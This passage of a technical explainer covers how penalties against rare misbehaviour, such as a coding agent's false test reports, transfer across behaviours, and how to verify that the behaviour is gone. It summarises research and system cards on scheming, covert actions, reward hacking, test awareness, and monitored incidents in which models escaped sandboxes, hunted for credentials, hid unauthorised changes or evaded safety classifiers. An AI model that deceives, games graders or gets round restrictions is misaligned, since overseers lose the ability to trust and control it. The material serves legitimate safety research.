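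Choosing prompts avoids this problem, because the agent still writes every token. If timeouts occur on 1 prompt in 5,000 in ordinary use and 1 in 5 in training, the weight for those episodes is 0.001, whatever their length. The developer can also choose a weight between 0.001 and 1. At 0.1, false reports have about 100 times their natural influence on training, but the needless warning still loses four times as much reward as it gains.

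## When penalising sampled cases also removes unsampled ones

Developers can deliberately produce only the kinds of false report they know how to elicit. The coding agent might also claim to have read a file it never opened, or to have checked a web page that failed to load, and training might never sample either claim. If penalising false test reports also makes these other claims rarer, a few dozen penalised samples may be enough for all of them. Otherwise, each kind needs its own samples.

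### The transfer fraction

In the two-outcome model, each penalised sample lowers the log-odds of the behaviour by s. Suppose it also lowers the log-odds of a rarer, related form by c × s. The **transfer fraction**, c, is 1 if the penalty affects both forms equally and 0 if it affects only the form that training penalised. After k penalised samples of the common form,

rare form's rate ≈ starting rate × e^(−c × k × s)

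With s = 0.1 and k = 230, a rare form that starts at 1 in a million ends up as follows:

| c | Reduction | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about ten-billionfold | 1 in 10 million billion |
| 0.1 | tenfold | 1 in 10 million |
| 0 | none | 1 in 1 million |

The common form falls by the same amount in all three cases, so a developer who measures only that form can't tell them apart.

Collecting 230 samples of the common form requires producing them deliberately, because the common form also becomes rarer as training penalises it. If it starts at 1 in 100, the example run of 2,048,000 episodes yields only 76 samples. By the end of the run, the common form is about 2,050 times as rare as at the start, but with c = 0.1 the rare form is only 2.1 times as rare.

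The transfer fraction matters most when a behaviour comes in many forms. Suppose the agent makes 100 kinds of false claim, each in 1 episode in a million, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer who wants to make every kind 100 times rarer by ordinary sampling needs:

| c between any two kinds | Penalised samples in total | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 9.9 million |
| 0.1 | 420 | 91 million |
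| 0 | 4,600 | 990 million |

Every row has the same total rate at the start. A forecast based on that rate alone assumes that c is 1 and could be too low by a factor of 100.

The transfer fraction, c, can also be negative. If penalising crude false reports leads the agent to write subtler ones, and c is −0.1, the 230 samples make the subtler form ten times as common. The value of c can also vary between pairs of behaviours. It will probably be higher for a reworded test report than for a false claim about a web page, because the reworded report is more similar to the original.

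### Rewards for good conduct in one domain

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far good conduct spreads when reinforcement learning rewards it. They generated difficult conversations about fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains that included health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the ordinary mixture alone.

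The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Scores improved even on a test of deceptive tool use, although the added training had not targeted tool use.

A narrower experiment gives better evidence about transfer. Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the added 5% to conversations about health and tested the model on 19 evaluations. It beat the comparison model on 17 of them, by 11.3 points on average. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, an improvement that rules about medical advice are unlikely to explain.

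The rewards, rather than the conversations, seem to have caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original rewards. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that both models answered.

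The gain was smaller on realistic material. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 of the 53 tests that used data from real ChatGPT traffic, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

The study shows that c can be above zero between quite different kinds of conduct. It doesn't show how large c is, because most of the results are average scores on different scales rather than rates of one behaviour. The training conversations were chosen to be difficult, so both good and bad conduct were probably common in them. A run with 30 false reports in two million episodes gives the model far less to learn from.

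### Training against one kind of covert action

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained against one kind of misconduct and tested for many others. Their concern was scheming, in which a model hides the fact that it is pursuing aims its developers don't share. Present models seldom do this coherently, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the main results, and a talk on the project, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explains the training:

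1. The models o3 and o4-mini attempted tasks with a written policy against deception in the prompt. The researchers kept the episodes in which both the actions and the reasoning followed the policy.
2. They trained the models to imitate those episodes with the policy removed from the prompt.
3. They applied reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding the models for their actions and ignoring their reasoning.

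All the training tasks against covert action had the same structure. A rule made the task impossible to finish unless the model secretly broke it, and the right response was to decline and say why. Training also included near-identical tasks that the model could finish openly, to discourage it from refusing everything. The 26 test evaluations were much more varied, covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and other misconduct.

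| Test | Before | After | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 37-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 32-fold |
| Deception in chats modelled on real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.8-fold |

The covert-action figures include only cases where people read the model's reasoning and found clear intent to deceive. According to the talk, a looser definition would roughly double the figures.

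The last row is the most relevant to the coding agent, because those chats include cases in which a model falsely claims to have improved a user's code. It also shows by far the smallest reduction. In log-odds, deception in the chats fell by about 0.3 times as much as covert actions did. This comparison is rough, since OpenAI cautions that the two tests used different methods. The ratio also isn't c, because both tests lie outside the training tasks. In the training tasks, covert actions fell to zero or nearly zero, and log-odds can't be calculated from a count of zero. If the log-odds of covert actions fell further in the training tasks than in the test, c for the chats is below 0.3.

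The training also reduced a behaviour the researchers had added on purpose. They trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then gave it the usual training against covert actions. The model sabotaged GPT-5 less often, and when it did, it tended to disclose it. The researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 secretly.

### Awareness of being tested

A model could pass all these tests without becoming more honest in general, by learning to recognise tests of honesty and being honest only in those. After the training, the share of episodes in which the reasoning explicitly mentioned a test of alignment or honesty rose to about 5% in both models. For o3, it had been about 2%.

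Stated awareness of being tested can't alone account for the fall in covert actions. If o3 mentioned being tested in an extra 3% of episodes and behaved honestly in all of them, its rate of covert actions would fall by at most 3 percentage points, but it fell by 12.6. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often that happens.

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning and let them continue from there. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Inserting such remarks into other episodes lowered it from 24% to 18%. So awareness suppresses covert actions, but many remain even when the reasoning contains an explicit remark that this is a test.

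Models can also become more aware of tests without honesty training. In a separate OpenAI run of reinforcement learning for general ability, with no safety training, the share of episodes in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. So if the rate of false reports falls over a long run, part of the drop may come from the model getting better at recognising tests, and that part would not appear in ordinary use.

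### Where transfer fades

**Midtraining**, which continues text prediction on selected documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning, has given weaker results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, another on 230,000 about systems that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

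The copies came out in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, but most of what the documents taught did not carry over to the model's own conduct. On tests of conduct in chat, the copy that had read about good systems and the copy that had read about bad ones did about equally well in all but two cases, and in one of those two the copy that had read about bad systems did better. The average scores of all three copies were not significantly different on tests with agents.

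Other documents have worked better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model on texts about the principles they wanted it to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The failure at OpenAI may therefore be due more to the documents used there than to midtraining in general.

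Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations very similar to a test can improve the test result and little else. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 episodes in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the test, and misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the assistant resisted, but training on such scenarios did not improve results on a broader automated audit.

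A dataset in which the assistant advises users about their own ethical dilemmas did as well on the original test as 28 times as much data resembling the test. The smaller dataset also produced the best overall result in the audit. These experiments mostly used imitation, but the researchers say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. This suggests that the coding agent may learn less from a thousand near-copies of one false test report than from a smaller, more varied set.

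Variety seems to help in reinforcement learning too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chats that contained harmful requests, then added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the chats. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on tests in which it acted as an agent, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured transfer more systematically. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to get twelve kinds of prompt. They trained a model to give harmful answers to one kind, then tested it on all twelve. Harmful answers spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. By analogy, penalising false test reports for one kind of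 software might reduce false test reports for other kinds more than it reduces false claims about web pages.

Removing the harmful answers depended less on the choice of prompts. When Askin and colleagues trained the misbehaving models on good answers of a single kind, the rate of harmful answers usually fell to nearly zero across 240 prompts on 29 subjects. But the models had only recently learned the behaviour, and they both learned and unlearned it by imitation. Behaviour that develops over a long run of reinforcement learning may be harder to remove.

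### How far learned cheating spreads

Transfer should also be visible when training rewards misconduct. In 2026, researchers trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose graders the models could cheat. The models discovered the exploits during training, without having read special documents about them. GPT-OSS-120B learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

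The habit carried over to programming tasks that differed from those in training. In one, the model could finish sooner by using more processors than the rules allowed. GPT-OSS-120B cheated more on this task as training went on, and it found methods the researchers had not expected. But transfer was inconsistent, even among tasks with a score to earn. In a maze task where the scoring rule was in a file the model could read, it seldom looked for the file, though it usually exploited the rule when it did.

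The models' general conduct hardly changed. On six tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misconduct, scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor both before and after training. This was true even when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was completely unacceptable and the models cheated anyway. Both base models do become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate harmful examples. The researchers think that their models learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general inclination to cheat. They also note that nearly all the tasks involved software and that a longer or better-tuned run might have had broader effects.

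Other experiments had different results. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned about exploits from documents, then learned to use them through reinforcement learning. The models began trying to sabotage safety work at about the same point in training as they learned to use the exploits.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, which the model they started from never did. It also gave advice on biological weapons when a grader would reward that. In tests with no clear grader or no reward for misconduct, it appeared aligned.

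In that experiment, cheating spread to much more serious acts, but only in situations where the model could earn a score. Similarity of subject may therefore be a poor guide to c. Penalties could carry over to every situation that resembles a graded task, whatever its subject, but not to a conversation about the same subject as the penalised cases in which nobody seems to be checking.

### Shared dispositions or narrow rules

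Many kinds of misconduct may draw on the same dispositions. If false test reports and false claims about files both come from a general readiness to mislead, then penalising one also reduces the other, and penalising a few cases can have a broad effect. The experiment with health conversations supports this, as does the broad recovery that Askin and colleagues found. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.107. A single underlying factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance, but left most of it unexplained.

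The other reading is that a model learns narrow rules that cover only the situations graded in training. A grader that compares the final report with the test log penalises only reports that contradict the log. An agent could avoid the penalty by following either "be honest" or "never contradict the log", but the second rule allows false claims that leave no record. If the grader also misses some false reports, the narrow rule can earn more reward than honesty, because the agent avoids the penalty and still benefits from false claims that escape notice. The patchy spread of learned cheating fits this reading, as does the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios similar to the usual blackmail test, it almost never resorts to blackmail in that test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

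The two readings may both be right about different kinds of training. The broadest improvements came from rewarding good conduct in varied situations or teaching the reasons for it, while repeated training on one type of situation often had narrower effects. The anti-scheming training was between the two because it combined a single type of task with a general policy, and its effect was large in the tests but modest in realistic chats. A penalty on one kind of false report, with no explanation, looks more like the narrow training, so a developer would be unwise to plan on a c close to 1.

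### Measuring the transfer fraction

Measuring c takes an ordinary training run and some extra sampling:

1. Choose several kinds of misconduct and measure the rate of each before training.
2. Penalise only one kind, and keep prompts that elicit the others out of the training data.
3. Train a second copy of the model in the same way but without the penalty, to show how much the rest of the training changes each rate.
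4. Measure every rate again in both copies. For each unpenalised kind, c is the fall in log-odds that the penalty caused, divided by the corresponding fall for the penalised kind.

Suppose the penalty takes false test reports from 10% to 0.1%, while false claims about files start at 1% and would stay there without it. A sample of 10,000 episodes after training would then contain:

| c | False claims about files, rate afterwards | Expected cases in 10,000 episodes |
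|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.63% | 63 |
| 0 | 1% | 100 |

Samples of this size can usually distinguish a c of 0.1 from zero. However, if the penalised behaviour disappears completely, its own fall in log-odds cannot be calculated.

A developer could separate the two readings by changing one thing at a time: the wording of the false claim, the subject, the tools, and whether the claim could be checked against a record. If penalties weaken a shared disposition, c should stay well above zero even for claims that can't be checked. It should be close to zero for those claims, and close to 1 for reworded test reports, if the model learns only a narrow rule.

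Another measurement would change what the model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a behaviour and another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how closely the model follows the grader. They check the method on two reward hackers that Redwood Research had built from GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. On a question of programming style, the difference was 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for the version trained to cheat. The difference changed much less for Kimi, which had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

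Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for general ability, before any safety training. Late in that training, the model's honesty in two tests depended far more on what it believed graders rewarded than it had earlier. A developer could use the method on the coding agent after penalising its false test reports. If the copy that believes graders reward claims of success starts making false reports again, the penalties mainly taught the agent what graders want.

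None of these studies has measured c for a penalised behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues report scores for many kinds of conduct, but no rates for a single penalised form and those related to it. The anti-scheming project measured rates, but it combined imitation with reinforcement learning and has no usable final rate for the behaviour it trained against. Askin and colleagues come closest, with a grid of twelve kinds of prompt, but they used only imitation. All three studied misconduct common enough to count in ordinary tests, so even a good estimate of c from such experiments might not hold for a behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes.

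## Checking that the behaviour is gone and stays gone

If the grader no longer flags false test reports at the end of training, the agent may have stopped making them. But the agent may also be wording them in ways the grader misses, the sampling settings may be hiding them, or the sample may be too small to contain any. A developer can test each explanation in turn, and should decide how to run the tests before looking at any results.

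### Stating the claim

No test can show that a behaviour has gone completely, because any number of clean episodes is consistent with some small rate. A testable claim names a rate, a set of prompts, the sampling settings and a grader. For the coding agent, it might read:

*On bug reports drawn at random from real use, at temperature 1 with no cut-off on unlikely tokens, fewer than 1 in 100,000 episodes end in a report that contradicts the test log. A program compares the two, and a person confirms each case.*

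This leaves out false claims about files, and reports on tests that produced no log. It also needs a rule for borderline cases. If the agent runs half the tests and writes "the tests look fine", the developer has to decide beforehand whether that counts, because it is tempting to say afterwards that it doesn't.

The rate also depends on whether it is counted per episode or per message. If each episode contains 50 messages and only the last can misreport the tests, a rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes is the same as 1 in 500,000 messages.

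### Choosing the size of the test

By the 3/n rule, 300,000 episodes with no case put the rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. The episodes have to be fresh, because those from training came from earlier versions of the agent, and they should cover as many different prompts as possible. A test that allows for a few cases has to be larger. The last column below gives the chance of passing if the agent's true rate is 1 in 215,000, where the example training run left it:

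| Cases allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 83% |

This agent fails the smallest test three times out of four, even though it shows the behaviour at less than half the allowed rate. It fails the largest test much less often, but that test takes nearly as many episodes as the training run.

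The developer should pick one row before testing. Suppose the developer starts with 300,000 episodes, extends the test to 474,000 if one case appears, and extends it again to 630,000 if a second appears. An agent whose rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass 9.4% of the time instead of 5%.

Grader errors change these numbers. If the grader recognises only 80% of false reports, the smallest test needs 375,000 episodes. If it also wrongly flags 1 honest report in 1,000, the person who confirms cases will have to check about 375 honest reports, which is still manageable.

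The claim that the rate fell tenfold is separate, because it also depends on the earlier measurement. Suppose the developer found three false reports in 30,000 episodes before training and none in 300,000 afterwards. If the rate had fallen exactly tenfold, both samples would contain the same number of cases on average, and all three cases would be in the earlier sample one time in eight. The result supports a rate below 1 in 100,000 after training, but not a fall of more than tenfold.

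### Using new prompts and graders

Testing with the grader used in training can make a fall in detected cases look like a fall in actual ones. Suppose the grader recognises 80% of the agent's false reports at the start and always misses the rest because of how the agent words them. Training penalises only the recognised ones, and the penalties do not carry over to the others:

| False reports | Before training | After training | Reduction |
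|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by the grader | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1.25 million | 100-fold |
| Missed by the grader | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | none |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 4.8-fold |

A test of 300,000 episodes would then contain about six false reports, with a 79% chance that the grader would flag none of them. The grader has not changed, but it now detects only 4% of the false reports that remain. A developer who still corrected for a detection rate of 80% would greatly underestimate how many there are.

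The new grader should use different evidence where possible. For example, it could rerun the tests itself instead of reading the agent's log. The developer should also try it on known false reports, including some that the training grader missed.

He and colleagues made this kind of check on the model that gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, had supplied PEARL's rewards and measured its results, so they had three other models grade the answers as well. The table gives the share of answers that each judge called misaligned. The original model is the one before any training on insecure code, and GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning:

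| Judge | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.4% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

All three judges ranked the training methods in the same order, so PEARL's lead does not depend on which of them is used. But their rates for the original model differed by a factor of almost twelve, so rates are comparable only when they come from the same judge.

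The developer should also set some prompts aside for testing before training starts, because an agent may learn to report honestly on the test suites it saw in training and misreport on others. He et al. tried 48 prompts that they had not used in training or in their main test. PEARL's rate of misaligned answers was 1.6% on these prompts, compared with 1.0% on the eight main prompts. The rates for supervised fine-tuning were 4.7% and 3.8%.

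Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a similar separation. Apart from a review of behaviour during training, none of its alignment assessments used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. Some assessments continued real sessions in which earlier models had misbehaved. Anthropic points out that this makes a new model look better than the earlier ones if it misbehaves just as badly but in different situations, so the tests need new material as well as old failures.

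### Changing the temperature and returning to risky prompts

A test at one temperature can miss a behaviour that appears at another. In their hint-following experiment, He and colleagues took one answer per question at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token. A model that followed the hint 30% of the time at temperature 1 could in principle score zero on that test. The coding agent's developer should test at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, at the settings customers use, and at one higher temperature.

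The higher temperature can also give an early warning. If a false report depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at temperature 1, the probability at 1.2 is about 1 in 15,000, so some 44,000 clean episodes at 1.2 would be as informative as 300,000 at 1. If it depends instead on five equally unlikely choices with the same combined probability at temperature 1, 60,000 clean episodes at 1.2 would be needed. The developer seldom knows which case applies, so the main test is still necessary after a clean result at 1.2, but finding a false report at 1.2 can make it unnecessary to run the main test.

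If the behaviour was concentrated in one kind of prompt, a test of only those prompts needs far fewer samples than a random test. In the timeout example, timeouts affect 1 prompt in 5,000, so a random test of 300,000 prompts includes about 60 of them. The developer could instead run 60 new timeout prompts and, if all the reports were honest, conclude that the agent misreports fewer than 5% of timeouts. Timeouts would then cause a false report in fewer than 1 in 100,000 episodes overall, the same limit the random test would give. Running 3,000 timeout prompts without a false report would lower the limit to 1 in 5 million. The calculation depends on knowing how common timeouts are, and the other prompts still need their own test.

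Monitoring real use can show which situations to test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. A test for that behaviour should therefore withhold credentials and break tools.

The developer can also start the agent in the middle of a bad episode, as PEARL does in training. External testers did this with Mythos Preview by giving it a history in which it had already sabotaged its safeguards. The model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage, although it took fewer harmful actions on its own initiative. Tests that always start from a clean prompt would miss this weakness.

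### Training the model further

Developers often keep training a model after removing a behaviour, and customers may fine-tune it too. He and colleagues therefore trained their repaired models further in two ways and measured the behaviour again. One used the data that had originally taught the behaviour, and the other used 6,000 harmless reasoning examples, half mathematics and half programming.

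The first table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed a planted hint to a wrong answer after more training on the original bad data. "Fine-tuning on corrections" means imitating a correction after a cut-off bad response:

| Method | Before | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
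| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

With the settings in He and colleagues' earlier draft, 2,000 examples amount to only about 16 updates. None of the methods made it hard for someone with the original data to restore the behaviour.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL. Both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower for supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest this was because the fine-tuning examples dealt directly with the hints that triggered the cheating. A developer who knows the exact trigger may therefore do well with supervised fine-tuning, which is the simpler method.

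Harmless training had a smaller effect:

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B before | GPT-OSS-20B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

GRPO's large fall on Qwen3-4B occurred because the model had collapsed during GRPO and ordinary reasoning examples then repaired it. They raised its accuracy on questions without hints from 25% to 51%.

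PEARL has the lowest final rate in every column, but on this task that seems to be mostly because it started lower. Harmless training about doubled GPT-OSS-20B's odds of cheating for all three methods. The 2,000 bad examples multiplied the odds by about 14 for PEARL, 9 for supervised fine-tuning and 8 for GRPO. These ratios are rough because the starting rates come from a handful of cases.

PEARL's durability is more convincing on the model trained on insecure code, which misbehaved without any particular trigger. The table shows its rate of misaligned answers as He and colleagues trained it on insecure code again. The first row is the original model, which had never needed repair:

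| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Here PEARL's odds rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.1 for GRPO and 4.4 for supervised fine-tuning. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of responses per prompt, 12 of 800 answers were misaligned after GRPO and 18,000 bad examples, but only one was misaligned after PEARL. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on harmless examples did not bring the behaviour back for any method, and it lowered the rate for supervised fine-tuning from 3.6% to 0.9%.

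He and colleagues repeated the tests at other learning rates, and the methods mostly ranked in the same order. The exception was hint-following at five times the usual learning rate, where 2,000 bad examples undid much of the suppression, whichever method had produced it.

Tests this small would miss changes of the same size in a rare behaviour. If harmless training also doubled the odds of a behaviour that a coding agent shows at a rate of 1 in 215,000, the rate would rise to about 1 in 107,000, only just within the limit. A 14-fold rise would take it to about 1 in 16,000.

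A developer therefore has to repeat the full test after the last stage of training. Between stages, a rise in the log-probability the model assigns to held-out false reports can be an early sign that the behaviour is returning, before there are enough new cases to count.

Later training may also reward the behaviour directly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company checks its training tasks for rewards the model could win by cheating. The check found numerous problems in time to fix them but missed some, and the model trained on the affected tasks.

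### Watching the model in use

Tests before release cannot include every situation, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for signs of misalignment, including on a week of real prompts from internal coding work. The company found no reason not to go ahead, but the most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed this behaviour, including that the worst behaviours were too rare to catch with the number of transcripts used and that its automated tester struggled to imitate very long sessions.

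In internal use, earlier versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents. A tester asked one version to escape from a restricted computer, and it did, but it then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked. Another version was asked to stop one evaluation job, but it shut down everyone's similar jobs as well. Other versions searched a computer's memory for credentials, or hid changes they had no permission to make. Anthropic believes these were reckless attempts to finish the assigned task and not the pursuit of a hidden goal.

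The card gives rates for several such behaviours:

| Behaviour | Measured on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access after being blocked | Training episodes | about 0.2% |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | Training episodes | about 0.05% |
| Succeeding in getting round them | Training episodes | about 0.01% |
| Trying to get round restrictions | Monitored completions | below 0.01% |
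| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Monitored completions | below 0.0002% |
| Clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing | Coding transcripts | below 1 in 1 million |

Anthropic changed the training several times with these behaviours in mind, and considers the final model greatly improved but not entirely free of them. All of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and monitoring found no clear cover-up by the final one. This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the training, because the versions may have done different work and Anthropic also added new safeguards against another of the behaviours, unauthorised data transfer. If a behaviour originally occurred in 1 in a million transcripts, it would take about 3 million transcripts without a single case to give strong evidence that the rate had fallen.

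Later models have similar published rates. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the same limit for a slightly different set of behaviours. That model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off.

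In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, the monitor flagged these actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is rare, but the flagged rate could be 1 in 11,000 or 1 in 10 million, so the figure is too imprecise to tell whether the actions became rarer from one model to the next. The 0.01% limit also equals the coding agent's starting rate of 1 in 10,000. A completion may be only part of a task, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. If each task took 100 completions and misconduct occurred in only one completion of an affected task, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could affect almost 1% of tasks.

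The true rate may also be higher than the detected rate. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outside partner, not the internal monitor, saw the model exploit a flaw in its restricted environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rates this incident as low severity.

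A behaviour that is rare on average can still be frequent in particular situations. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure that training has suppressed every misaligned pattern in every situation. It considers severe harm from such patterns unlikely at current capability levels. Its main concern is that certain situations might reliably trigger an otherwise rare action and also be ones where that action could do real damage.

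After releasing the coding agent, the developer could automatically compare its reports with the test logs, having decided in advance how many false reports would trigger an investigation. At the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 300,000 sessions contains three false reports on average and eight or more only 1.2% of the time, so eight confirmed cases would be a reasonable threshold. If the rate had returned to 1 in 10,000, the batch would contain about 30. Each confirmed case also provides a realistic prompt for the next test.

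### Signs of failure and likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader finds almost no false reports, but a new grader finds many | The remaining false reports use wordings that the training grader misses | Improve the training grader, train again, and test with another new grader |
| The agent is honest on training prompts but not on new ones | It has learned a narrow rule | Train on more varied prompts |
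| False reports appear only without a sampling cut-off | The cut-off hid them during training | Train and test without one |
| The rate falls at temperature 1 but not at higher temperatures | The model has become more certain of everything | Check whether entropy collapsed |
| The rate stops falling while the grader still finds cases | A KL penalty, an entropy bonus or other training is pushing the rate back up | Reduce these one at a time |
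| The rate stops falling because hardly any cases appear | There are too few samples to penalise | Produce the behaviour deliberately |
| False reports disappear, but vague reports or needless warnings become common | The reward barely distinguishes these from honest reports | Mark down vagueness and needless warnings |
| The behaviour disappears, but accuracy collapses | Training has damaged the model | Return to an earlier version and use gentler updates |
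| The overall rate is low, but one kind of prompt often fails | The behaviour is concentrated | Train on that kind of prompt and test it separately |
| The behaviour returns after later training | A later grader rewards it, or the suppression was shallow | Check the later rewards, and try training from bad openings |
| Tests are clean, but users report cases | The tests lack a situation found in real use, or the model recognises them as tests | Build new tests from real sessions |
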